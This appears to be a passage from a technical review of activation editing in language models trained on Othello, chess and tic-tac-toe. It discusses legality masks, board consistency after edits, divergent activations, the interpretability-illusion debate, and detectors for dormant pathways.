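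On new puzzles, the vector for the matching tactic multiplied the solution's probability by about 1.5 (geometric mean), and all three vectors together multiplied it by about 2.2.

The three vectors are probably less specific than their names suggest. Poupart and colleagues scaled each vector to change the move probabilities by the same amount, with a target Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of 0.1. For small edits, the KL divergence grows with the square of the edit's size, so three unrelated vectors should produce about 0.3 together, and three identical ones about 0.9. The measured value was 0.69, so the vectors seem to overlap a good deal. They may all make the model generally more likely to play the kind of move that solves puzzles.

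The mask also affects what this limit on the KL divergence controls. If the unedited model gives almost all its probability to legal moves, then

KL before masking ≈ KL after masking + ln(1/L)

where L is the legal probability after the edit. An edit that moved half the probability to illegal moves would add 0.69 to the true change, nearly seven times the limit, and the masked measurement would not register it. The construction of the vector has the same blind spot. The logits of illegal moves don't appear in the masked log π(a), so nothing discourages the vector from raising them.

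The edits are small, though, and may have left the probability of illegal moves unchanged. One could settle this by running the network with and without the edit, applying the softmax before the mask, and reporting the probability on illegal moves, 1 − L, in both cases.

A high value of 1 − L after an edit is a sign of damage only if the value was clearly lower in the unedited network. If illegal moves were always masked during training, the network was never trained to keep their logits low. The output used by Poupart and colleagues has 1,858 entries, and a typical position has only a few dozen legal moves, so a network with equal logits for every entry would give about 98% of its probability to illegal moves.

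Even a rise in 1 − L might be harmless in practice for a network trained with a mask, because the network never learned to avoid illegal moves on its own. The check is most informative for models like Karvonen's, which had to learn the rules from game records alone.

A mask also has to be based on a particular board. Behaviour steering needs a mask based on the original board, but that mask would invalidate a test of a state edit. If an edit deleted the pawn on e2 from the starting position, the mask would still block the bishop move f1c4, and the network could not make the moves that would show the deletion had worked.

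### Copying a choice from another board

In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) trained small general-purpose language models to play tic-tac-toe by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of having it imitate examples. The prompt describes a board and the model writes out its move, so illegal moves are possible.

The experiment used 100 pairs of similar boards with different best moves. For each pair, the model ran on one board with its activation at the answer position replaced by the activation from the other board, the donor. With this patch at layer 25 of 28, the model chose the donor board's best move in 66 of the 100 cases, compared with 10 without the patch and 12 with an activation from an unrelated board.

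A match with the donor's best move is little evidence of whether the move is legal on the board in the prompt. The choice of pairs matters a great deal here. X moves first in tic-tac-toe, so a legal board has either as many Xs as Os or one more X. Nagar and Tan's published algorithm for this experiment pairs boards that differ at exactly one square. Replacing an X with an O would change the difference between their counts by two, so the two boards could not both be legal. One board must therefore have a piece where the other has an empty square, and it must be X's turn on one and O's on the other.

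In the dataset, the numbers 1 to 9 stand for X's moves and 10 to 18 for O's. If all 100 pairs are legal boards that differ at one square, the donor's best move always belongs to the wrong player, so all 66 successful patches produced a move that is illegal on the prompt's board. If the pairs instead keep the same player to move, for example by shifting one piece to another square, a copied move is illegal only when its square is already occupied in the prompt.

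An illegal move of this kind is a fault if the patch changed only the model's choice of move, because the move should then be legal on the board in the prompt. If the patch made the model represent the donor board, it was a state edit with that board as its target, and the donor's best move is legal there by definition.

The layer at which the patch worked suggests that it changed the model's choice of move rather than its representation of the board. The same patch at layers 13, 17 and 21 left the model's behaviour unchanged, and Nagar and Tan conclude that the model turns the board into a move in the late layers. By layer 25 the activation may already contain the answer, in which case the patch copies it. The board edits in Othello and chess worked best in the middle layers, where the model still had to calculate its moves from the board. The tic-tac-toe prompt also describes the whole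 board, so after a patch in the middle layers the model can still retrieve the original board from earlier token positions.

The test with unrelated boards does not rule out copying. An unrelated board usually has a different best move from the paired one, so a patch that copied the unrelated board's answer would rarely produce the move that counts as a success. Counting how often the model gives the unrelated board's best move would be more informative. A high count would mean that the patch transfers finished answers, whether or not they are legal on the board in the prompt.

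## Whether the whole edited position hangs together

A model can make a legal move without representing a coherent position. Suppose an edit deletes White's pawn on e2 from the starting position, and the edited model then gives f1c4 a probability of 30% and e2e4 a probability of 10%. The bishop can reach c4 only if e2 is empty, while e2e4 needs a piece on e2, so no board allows both moves. If the model plays f1c4, a legality check still counts the edit as a success, but the model might contradict that move later by playing e2e4 on its next turn.

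An edited model is *globally consistent* if a single target board accounts for all its moves, now and later in the game. Write B′ for the target board and B′·m₁…m_k for the position after k further legal moves. For every such continuation, global consistency requires

moves the model treats as legal after m₁…m_k = legal moves on B′·m₁…m_k

The scores for board edits in Othello and chess cover only the first move after the edit (k = 0). Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition of a world model has the same limit, because they leave the effects of actions to future work. Later moves matter partly because they test more of the board. A square that the edit changed by mistake may not affect which moves are legal at first, but it probably will a few moves later.

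### Why an edit can come apart

Later layers can undo an edit because they still have access to the unedited activations at earlier moves. For example, when Li and colleagues flipped a disc on C4 at layer 5 of an Othello model, the probe showed its old colour again after the next layer. When they repeated the edit at later layers, the model eventually stopped restoring the old colour.

Later layers do not always undo an edit this completely, since editing a single middle layer often changes the moves as intended. The kind of edit may matter. Gradient descent may move the activation just far enough to change the probe's output, which the next layer could easily reverse, whereas a large added vector moves it further past that point.

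Keeping the edited board consistent is harder at the next move. Each layer reads the output of the layer below at the same position and earlier ones, so an edit to the output of layer ℓ at position t can affect position t + 1 only from layer ℓ + 1 upwards. The first ℓ layers at position t + 1 compute the board from unedited activations. In an 8-layer Othello model edited at layer 5, only layers 6 to 8 at the next position can use the edited activation, and by then the model has mostly finished computing the board.

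A reader commenting on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 analysis of an Othello model, makes the same point about unedited models: a transformer cannot use its finished board from one move to compute the board for the next. Late layers might still pick up the edited disc from the previous position, but they would have to switch its label, because "mine" becomes "yours" when the turn changes. A single edit should therefore fade after one move unless the researcher repeats it at each new position.

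Models that write out their reasoning could behave differently. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) notes that a chain of thought sends information from deep layers back to shallow ones, because the model reads its own text. If an edited model wrote "e2 is empty" before moving, every layer could use that sentence at later positions. Othello and chess models write only moves, so they can't write such a sentence. If an edited chess model plays f1c4 from the starting position, the game record then contains an illegal move, which the model has rarely or never seen in training.

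Another possible remedy is to change the training. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines a *belief state* as a summary b of the record that predicts everything afterwards as well as the full record does:

E[f(future) | b] = E[f(future) | record], for every bounded function f

It trains transformers to form such summaries by making them predict their own next activation. Editing a belief state would be more likely to affect all later outputs, but the transformer might still use the old moves if it can attend to them.

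### Side effects on other squares

Deleting one piece can also disturb the others. When Karvonen deleted the pawn on c2, his probe no longer found it, but it also read the other pawns less distinctly. The algebra of probes explains how this can happen. Subtracting the column wᵢ for one piece changes the score for another piece, with column wⱼ, to

wⱼ·(x − αwᵢ) = wⱼ·x − α(wⱼ·wᵢ)

The other score stays the same only if the two columns are at right angles. Karvonen's probes have 64 × 13 = 832 columns of 512 numbers each, so the columns cannot all be at right angles to one another. Columns for the same type of piece may overlap especially strongly, which would fit what happened to the pawns.

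One solution is to set the probe's readings for the whole board at once. The linear-probe edits by Brodjian and colleagues do this in Othello, where the 512 numbers in the model's internal state are enough to set all 64 × 3 = 192 scores independently. Karvonen's chess model also has 512 numbers, too few to set its 832 scores independently.

Li and colleagues tried something similar with gradient descent, but increasing the penalty for changing other tiles did not clearly reduce the errors. Either accidental flips caused few of the errors, or the penalty did not prevent the flips.

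Karvonen's illustration covers one position, and he does not say whether the other pawns' moves became less reliable there. A chess program could check this by comparing the probabilities of those pawns' legal and illegal moves before and after the edit.

### Different move orders, same board

The records e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 and g1f3 e7e5 e2e4 lead to the same position. If a model represents only the position, its activations should be the same after both, and an edit that works after one should work after the other. Davis and colleagues tested the first part of this on their 12-layer chess model. They took the final activations from 200,000 move sequences and grouped together those that ended on the same board, keeping only groups of about ten or more. They then measured how closely the activations in a group point in the same direction:

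T = average cosine similarity within groups − average cosine similarity between random pairs

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The last column below gives Cohen's d, the difference divided by the standard deviation among random pairs.

| Layer | T | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before the first layer) | 0.04 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 1.0 |
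| 5 | 0.44 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 0.54 | 5.1 |
| 12 | 0.70 | 7.6 |

The difference was statistically significant at every layer. Davis and colleagues conclude that the model's representation does not depend on the path to a position, so the same edit should work whenever that position occurs. The results support reusing an edit across games, because if activations for the same board are similar, a vector that removes a pawn from one will probably remove it from the others.

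However, activations with similar directions can still differ. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.9 differ by a vector 45% as long as either of them. That is a large difference in this model, where an edit about half as long as the rescaled activation is enough to delete a piece. The part that differs could easily include information about the old game.

The comparison with random pairs is also easy to pass. Random pairs usually differ in move number and in most of their pieces, whereas sequences that reach the same board are often the same length and may end with the same move. The test is significant even at layer 0, where the model has not yet computed anything about the board, so shared surface features must account for some of the similarity. In the last layers, activations may also be similar because the model is about to predict the same moves. Comparing boards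 that differ by a single pawn would be more informative. If activations for these pairs are as similar as activations for the same board, the test is weak evidence that the model separates an original board from a target board.

Some differences between records are even desirable, because castling rights and the players' skill depend on more than the current arrangement of the pieces.

### One board or many local rules

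*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* argues that an 8-layer model trained on random games works out the board with many independent rules, each limited to a small area. Roughly, one rule in the first two layers pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs" when someone plays A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied. If B4 or C4 is actually "mine", the rule is wrong and later layers have to correct it. The probe's readings for many tiles also rise and fall from layer to layer, as expected if rules that are usually but not always correct were outweighing one another.

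The same analysis found local rules in how the model gets from the board to the legal moves. Othello has 1,036 patterns that make a move legal, each a line of opposing discs with one of the mover's own discs at the end. For 75.2% of them, a neuron in the model's middle or later layers detects the pattern almost perfectly, with an F1 score above 0.99 (1 would mean no false alarms and no misses). In most of these layers, switching off such neurons lowered the probability of the matching move by 1.5% on average and barely changed the probabilities of other moves. In the last layer, it raised the matching move's probability by 15%, perhaps because those neurons even out the probabilities of the legal moves.

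The analysis does not rule out that the model also learned a single compact algorithm. One reader objects that any program that checks legality in parallel would look like many unrelated local checks, and that the checks amount to an algorithm if a short description can generate them all. This objection is convincing for the step from board to moves, because a move is legal if any one of its patterns is present, so a collection of accurate pattern detectors is the rule of the game. The objection is less convincing for the step of working out the board, because the rule about A4 is wrong in some positions.

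Both sets of local rules are compatible with a shared board representation between them. If all the pattern detectors read a disc's colour from the same vector, one edit changes every move that depends on that disc. If some of them infer the colour from the moves played, the edit doesn't affect those detectors. The very low error rates after edits towards impossible boards suggest that most detectors do share the representation. The rules that work out the board threaten consistency more, because they read the unedited record of moves and will produce the old disc again at the next position. The model could therefore have one coherent board at every move and still lose the edit from one move to the next.

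### Testing whole continuations

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of why a legal next move can be weak evidence that a model tracks the position. Players take turns dropping discs into seven columns, and a move is legal unless the column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a model that ignores the position and picks columns at random makes a legal next move in more than 99% of positions.

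A classic result called the Myhill–Nerode theorem suggests a better test. In a system with finitely many states, any two different states (after merging those that behave identically) have some continuation that is valid from one and not from the other. That continuation may be many moves long. Vafa and colleagues derive two tests from this:

- **Compression.** Take two records that lead to the same state. The model should accept the same continuations after both.
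- **Distinction.** Take two records that lead to different states. The model should accept the continuations that are valid after only one of them, and only after that one.

A model "accepts" a continuation if it gives every token a probability above 1%. Distinction is scored by precision, the share of the model's distinguishing continuations that are correct, and recall, the share of the true distinguishing continuations that the model identifies. Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to both Othello models from the 2022 study and to models trained on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan.

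| Model | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Manhattan, random routes | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Manhattan, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

Both Manhattan models choose a legal turn almost 100% of the time. The one trained on random routes also scored 100% on compression when the test covered only the next turn, but 50% when it covered full continuations. Checking only one step after an edit could be misleading in the same way.

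Of the two Othello models, the one that passes these tests is also the one on which board edits work well. This fits the idea that edits need a single representation of the board, though two models are not much evidence.

The championship model's score of zero on compression probably makes it look worse than it is. Vafa and colleagues sample 30 continuations for each pair of records, and one disagreement is enough to fail the pair. If the model agreed on 90% of continuations, a pair would pass only about 4% of the time. A model of expert play may also give a weak but legal move a probability slightly above 1% after one record and slightly below 1% after another, without treating it as illegal in either case.

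Their detour test does not depend on this threshold. While a model plays out a game, the experimenters sometimes replace its chosen move with a random legal one, then check whether the whole game is legal. With no replacements, all of the championship model's games were legal. When each move had a 1% chance of being replaced, 66% of its games were legal, and when the chance was 10%, 5% were. A game lasts about 60 moves, so at the 1% rate roughly 55% of games have no replacement, and only about a quarter of the games with replacements can have stayed legal. For the model trained on random games, at least 96% of games were legal at every replacement rate.

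Li, Viégas and Wattenberg reply to tests of this kind that behaviour alone cannot establish a world model. A program could play perfect tic-tac-toe by looking up each sequence of moves in a table, and it would pass both tests without representing a board in any useful sense. They look inside the network because they want to know whether good performance will extend to new situations. Their criticism is fair when the tests are used to show how a model works, but it matters less for edits, where the researcher has already changed the model's internal state and wants to know how its behaviour changes.

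*Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) applies the same two ideas to neurons. For two prompts that lead to the same state, it compares the sets of active neurons, N₁ and N₂:

compression = |N₁ ∩ N₂| ÷ |N₁ ∪ N₂|

The paper concludes that transformers that write out intermediate steps recover the underlying states on state-tracking problems. Writing down each state gives these models a way to carry it forward that Othello and chess models lack.

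The compression test would also work for board edits. For the e2 deletion, a researcher could run the edited model on the old record and the unedited model on a real game that reaches the target board. The researcher could then sample long continuations from each model and check whether the other accepts them.

### Following an edited game for many moves

A more direct test is to continue the game after the edit and check every move. An edited disc can affect other discs within two moves, as in the earlier five-disc Othello example. Black has opened at E3, and the edit turns the black disc on E5 white. White now plays D3 and Black plays C3, both legal with or without the edit. On the original board, C3 traps the white disc on D4 against the black disc on E5, so D4 turns black. On the target board, E5 is white, so D4 stays white, and the two boards now differ on two tiles instead of one.

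White's next move shows whether the model has kept up:

| Board the model represents | Legal moves for White |
|---|---|
| Original (E5 and D4 black) | D2, F3, F5 |
| Target (E5 and D4 white) | B2, D2, E2, F2, F3, F4 |
| Incoherent (E5 white, D4 black) | B2, D2, E2, F3 |

A model with the incoherent board would make only moves that are legal on the target board, so its legal move rate would be perfect, but it would wrongly treat F2 and F4 as illegal. Repeating the original edit at E5 after every move would produce this board if the model otherwise followed the old game, so the researcher has to update the target and edit D4 as well.

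A full test could work as follows:

1. Edit the model and let it choose a move.
2. Play the move on the target board in a game program, and on the original board too for as long as the moves are legal there.
3. Choose a reply that is legal on the target board and add both moves to the record.
4. Repeat for 20 moves or so, and check the model's probabilities against both boards each time.

The researcher should run this test once with a single edit, to measure how long the edit lasts, and once with an updated edit at every new position, to measure whether repeated edits can keep the position coherent. An unedited model provides the baseline, because the legal move rate may stay high even if the edit disappears after one move.

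No published study of Othello or chess models appears to have tested whether the whole edited position is consistent. Brodjian and colleagues score only the next step after an edit. Karvonen's edits have to last for several characters, because his notation uses that many for a move, but he stops after one move. He did run skill edits through whole games, but they were not meant to change the board. Vafa and colleagues use detours to test whole games, but only in unedited models.

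The closest work seems to be a 2026 study by Liu and Chen, which Brodjian and colleagues describe in their literature review. It compares what a model generates over many steps after an edit with what a simulator produces after the same change. However, Liu and Chen train both the model and the edits on such changed trajectories, so we cannot tell from their method how long an edit would last in a model trained only on ordinary game records.

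## Valid answers reached by the wrong route

An edit to a chess model can produce the right moves through a computation that the model never performs on real game records. So even if an edited model played legal moves on the target board for twenty turns, that would not show that the model normally represents the board where the researcher edited it and chooses its moves from that representation.

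### The inference, premise by premise

For the deletion of the pawn on e2, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. The edit changed one variable, the contents of e2, from "white pawn" to "empty".
2. The output was right for the new value, since the model played f1c4.
3. Therefore the model normally uses this variable, in this way, to work out which moves are legal.

The first premise is false if the edit also changed other squares, or if the edited direction only correlates with the contents of e2. The second premise is weak evidence if the move was already legal before the edit, as g1f3 would be. Even if both premises are true, the conclusion also requires that the later layers process the edited activation in the same way as a natural one.

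This extra premise matters to a researcher who wants to explain how the unedited model works, but not to one who only wants to control the output.

### Activations that no input produces

Edits often create activations unlike any that the model produces on natural inputs. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, give a geometric example. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a circle of radius r. Relative to the centre, one natural point lies at (r, 0) and another at (0, r). A patch that takes the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), whose distance from the centre is

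√(r² + r²) = r√2

or about 1.41r. The patched point lies outside the circle, although each of its coordinates is normal by itself. Grant and colleagues prove that, among convex shapes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes rule this out.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) also proves that adding a random vector to an activation almost surely gives one that no prompt produces exactly. The same is true of almost every point in the space, including points extremely close to natural activations, so the result is little reason for concern on its own. How far and in which direction the edit moves the activation matters more.

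Grant and colleagues therefore measured the shift for three methods on language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: adding a difference of averages, replacing activations with SAE reconstructions, and distributed alignment search. They used the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the average distance that the points of one cloud must move to turn it into another. All three methods shifted the activations further than the natural variation between samples. SAE reconstruction did so even without any change to a feature. A shift may not affect anything the researcher cares about, so Grant and colleagues do not conclude that the methods are invalid.

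Some board edits unavoidably move the model's activations outside their natural range. Erasing an Othello disc usually gives an impossible board, and an activation that fully represents such a board can't match any natural one. Requiring every edit to stay within the natural range would therefore rule out informative tests on impossible boards.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless if later computation ignores it. The simplest case is a change v that the next weight matrix W maps to zero:

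W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

Adding a change to a model's activations does not undermine a claim about its output if the output stays the same for every activation the claim covers. For example, later layers might use only the sign of some coordinate. An edit could then give that coordinate a value that never occurs alongside the other coordinates' values, but the output would not change as long as the sign stayed the same.

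A *pernicious* divergence activates a pathway that is silent on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues construct a small network with four inputs and three units:

- unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
- unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network answers "A" if the three units add up to more than zero, and "B" otherwise. Each class has two natural activations. The average A activation minus the average B activation is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding this difference to either B activation should change the answer to "A".

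| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both edits succeed, but the first works only through unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input. Someone who saw only the answers would wrongly conclude that the first edit had used the network's normal way of recognising A.

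Grant and colleagues then move the edited activation to the nearest mixture of natural A activations, which is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). The score drops to zero and the edit fails. They take this to confirm that the success depended on the divergence. But the same correction also undoes the second edit, which worked through unit 1 as a natural A does. This network does not treat the halfway point between two natural A activations as an A. Moving an edit back towards natural activations can therefore remove genuine successes as well as false ones.

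An edit can also have a side effect that appears only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, the network gives a third answer, "C", only when a separate context value exceeds a threshold of at least 1. After the first edit, a value of 0.75 is enough. The edit looks correct whenever the context value is low, so the only way to find the fault is to test more contexts. This is one more reason to test a chess edit on many positions and later moves.

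### A pathway that is normally dormant

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already shown how patching a single direction can create a route to the right answer. Their smallest example copies a number x from input to output through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x), y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

Unit 1 contains the input but has no effect on the output. Unit 2 could affect the output but is always zero. Unit 3 does all the work. Now run the network on x = 1 and patch in the activation from x′ = 5, but only along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the first two units. The activation becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output is

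0·3 + 2·2 + 1·1 = 5

The output is correct for the new input, although unit 3 was not patched. The patch switched on unit 2 through the information in unit 1.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer language model, using the same kind of name task as Sutter and colleagues. In one example, Mary and John visit a shop, John gives some milk to someone, and the model should complete the sentence with "Mary". They used distributed alignment search to look for a direction that represents which name came first, and patched it to make the model answer "John" instead. They tried this in the residual stream and inside the feed-forward step of the same layer.

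A feed-forward step in this model expands the vector to 3,072 hidden values, which a matrix then compresses to 768. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden values, or three quarters, therefore have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues test for a dormant pathway by removing the part of the direction that doesn't affect later computation and patching again. If the direction is genuine, the effect should remain. In the table, the shift is the percentage by which the patch reduces the correct name's logit lead over the other name. At 100%, the two names have equal logits.

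| What the patch replaces | Shift | Answers changed to the other name |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward step, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Feed-forward step, all hidden values | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream, whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

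Most of the feed-forward direction's effect depends on a component that cannot affect the output by itself, and patching all the hidden values does not reproduce the effect. The residual-stream direction has neither problem. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with an effect stronger than 46.7% after replacing the feed-forward weights with random ones. Sutter and colleagues similarly aligned an algorithm with untrained networks.

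They report similar results for facts. A patch along one direction can make GPT-2 XL, a larger model, place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect disappears without the ignored part of the direction. They suggest this explains why researchers can overwrite a fact by editing the weights of a layer that does not seem to store it.

### Is it an illusion, and how common is it?

Makelov and colleagues call this effect an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), from the group that developed distributed alignment search, disagree. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, they regard such cases as ordinary facts about how networks distribute information over many units. Natural activations vary in many directions, including some that have no effect on later layers, so even a good direction may have a part that those layers ignore.

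The paper illustrates this with the three-unit network. Unit 3, the genuine route, has direction (0, 0, 1). The part of this direction that the output weights act on is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this part alone gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the genuine direction seems to fail the test.

This counterexample depends on a detail of scaling. The formula that Makelov and colleagues give for patching along a direction requires a vector of length 1. With the readable part rescaled to (0, 2, 1)/√5, the patch changes the output by

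(4/√5) × √5 = 4

and the result is 5 again. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the supposed illusion larger, but in this example it removes it. The test does not come out well either. The dormant direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 has the same readable part after rescaling, so the test cannot tell the two directions apart in this network. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that the labels "dormant" and "genuine" are somewhat artificial here, because rotating the axes swaps them.

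Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments on real models are stronger. The feed-forward patch changed only 4.2% of answers in a model that solves the task 91.6% of the time, which they read as a failure to find any relevant structure. They add that the shift can be large even when the model's behavior barely changes, since a fall in a name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a shift of about 50%. GPT-2, however, starts with average odds of about 33 to 1 for the correct name, and a shift of 46.7% reduces them to roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components usually contribute to such a task, so three patches of this size would change the answer.

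In their experiments on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only produce one particular answer and would probably fail on any other pair. The objection is convincing, but it does not apply to the name task, where the test sentences used new names, objects and places.

The dispute leaves open how common dormant pathways are in practice. The problem is less likely to affect the board edits in Othello and chess than the feed-forward patch. Most of these edits change the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider the problem less likely because every earlier update at that position passes through it. Most also use probes trained only to read the board, which helps against both this problem and Sutter and colleagues' objection.

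### Planting pathways to test the detectors

In a real model, nobody knows which successful edits took the wrong route, so nobody can check a method for detecting them. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solve this by planting hidden pathways in four pretrained language models: GPT-2 Small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. (This is not the study of edited trajectories mentioned earlier.)

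Each planted unit computes

a = ReLU(u·x − b)

Here x is the rescaled input to a later feed-forward step, u is a fixed direction, and the threshold b lies slightly above the largest value of u·x on any of the benchmark's prompts. The unit is therefore silent on all of them and leaves the model's answers unchanged. If an edit pushes the activation past the threshold, the unit fires and can influence the answer. Liu and Chen plant 24 such units at a time, in four ways:

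- **silent**: the unit is a new one that acts on the output directly;
- **hijacked**: it drives one existing neuron;
- **distributed**: it drives 64 existing neurons;
- **in-range**: it drives 128 existing neurons but never pushes any of them outside its natural range, so only the combination of values is unusual.

In one task, the planted models choose between "is" and "are" after a phrase such as "The keys near the cabinet". In the other, they choose between "he" and "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that". An edit succeeds if the model gives the answer that fits the variable's other value, such as "she" in the king example. Liu and Chen then repeat the edit with the planted units switched off. If the answer changes back, the edit had succeeded by the wrong route. They ran 1,405,500 edits in 928 configurations.

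**Scoring a detector.** A detector scores each successful edit by how suspicious it looks. Liu and Chen evaluate these scores with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-route success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one, with ties counting half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. An AUROC of 0.21 means the genuine success looks more suspicious in about 79% of pairs.

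An obvious detector measures how far the edited activation lies from natural ones. Liu and Chen tried two versions, which measured the distance to the nearest natural activation and to a flat surface fitted through nearby natural activations. On the he/she task, both detectors were worse than guessing for every model and every kind of pathway, with AUROCs from 0.21 to 0.46. On the other task, neither exceeded 0.62.

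Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, typical-looking edit change the answer, while a genuine success often needs a larger one. This probably depends on how strongly the planted units act, which Liu and Chen chose. Weaker units might need larger edits and be easier to detect by distance. The results still show that a small distance does not guarantee the right route.

**Clamping later neurons.** Their own detector, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), looks at what happens after the edit:

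1. Run the model on natural prompts that lead to the same answer as the edit, and record the range of each later feed-forward neuron, leaving out the most extreme 0.2% of values.
2. Run the edited model again, forcing each of these neurons to stay within its range.
3. Measure how much of the model's preference for its answer disappears, as a fraction of its typical preference on natural prompts.

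In symbols, if D is the difference between the two answers' logits,

HPC = max(0, sign(D) × (D − D_clamped)) ÷ median |D| on natural prompts

For example, if the edited model's preference for "she" is 4, clamping reduces it to 1, and a typical preference is 3, then HPC is 1. Divergence that doesn't affect later neurons gives an HPC of zero.

The table shows the range of AUROCs across all models and both tasks. The last method moves the later activations towards nearby natural ones before clamping them.

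| Detector | Silent, hijacked or distributed pathways | In-range pathways |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to a fitted surface | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Clamping | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Local correction, then clamping | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Clamping works well when the pathway pushes individual neurons outside their natural range, partly because of how the test is built. For silent units, clamping amounts to switching off the planted pathway, which is also how Liu and Chen identify wrong-route successes, and they describe this case as a sanity check. Pathways that keep neurons within their natural range are a harder test, and clamping alone is unreliable on them. The local correction helps with these pathways on some models and tasks but does no better than guessing for Qwen2.5-7B on the he/she task.

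### Edits that find the shortcut

Planted pathways matter most when researchers train the edit on the model's output. Liu and Chen ran distributed alignment search on models with silent, hijacked or distributed pathways. On the he/she task, the planted units supplied more than half of the final preference in 81–100% of the successful edits. On the is/are task, where the natural signal is stronger, that share was between 0.2% and 76%. High interchange intervention accuracy on the he/she task would therefore be no evidence of how the model normally performs it.

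An edit can also activate a pathway without being trained to. Liu and Chen trained directions on the original models, then applied them to the planted models at 0.2 to 4 times the normal strength. The same three kinds of pathway dominated 31–77% of the successes on the he/she task. This finding is more relevant to board edits because a direction found without using the pathway can still activate it when the edit is too strong, and researchers choose the strength of board edits by looking at the moves.

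Clamping revealed almost no suspicious cases among ordinary edits to unmodified models. For every method and task, at most 0.8% of successes in GPT-2 and the two Pythia models had an HPC above 1, and none did in Qwen2.5-7B.

Liu and Chen then made the search harder by excluding the direction that normally works best, along with the directions in which activations vary most. With one of these high-variance directions excluded, Pythia-6.9B still produced 2,232 successes, and none had an HPC above 1. This suggests that the genuine signal extends beyond the excluded directions, as Wu and colleagues had argued. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, 49 of 154 successes (about 32%) on the is/are task had an HPC above 1, as did 10 of 71 on the he/she task. Liu and Chen call these cases only candidates, because an unmodified model has no planted units to switch off. Later layers can also compensate for clamping,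 which makes HPC harder to interpret.

The low figures for ordinary edits are evidence only against pathways that push single neurons outside their range. In the planted models, HPC exceeded 1 for 80–94% of wrong-route successes through such pathways, but for at most 2.6% of those through in-range pathways. The method also misses pathways that run through attention or other token positions.

### Returning edited activations to the natural range

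If unusual activations are the problem, one remedy is to make edited activations more natural. Grant and colleagues add a penalty when they train the edit. For each edit, they average natural activations that already have the intended values of the variables, and call the average h_CL, a counterfactual latent vector. The penalty for an edited activation ĥ is

½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½cos(ĥ, h_CL)

The penalty falls as the edited activation approaches the average in position and direction. On a 7-billion-parameter model, giving this penalty a small weight reduced the divergence without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. In a small artificial task, a version of the penalty limited to the relevant directions reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy was above 99% in both cases. The resulting edits also generalized better to classes that Grant and colleagues had left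 out of training.

In chess, suitable natural activations exist whenever a real game can reach the target board. For the board without the e2 pawn, a researcher could run the unedited model on several game records that lead to it and average the resulting activations. No such records exist for a board that no game can reach.

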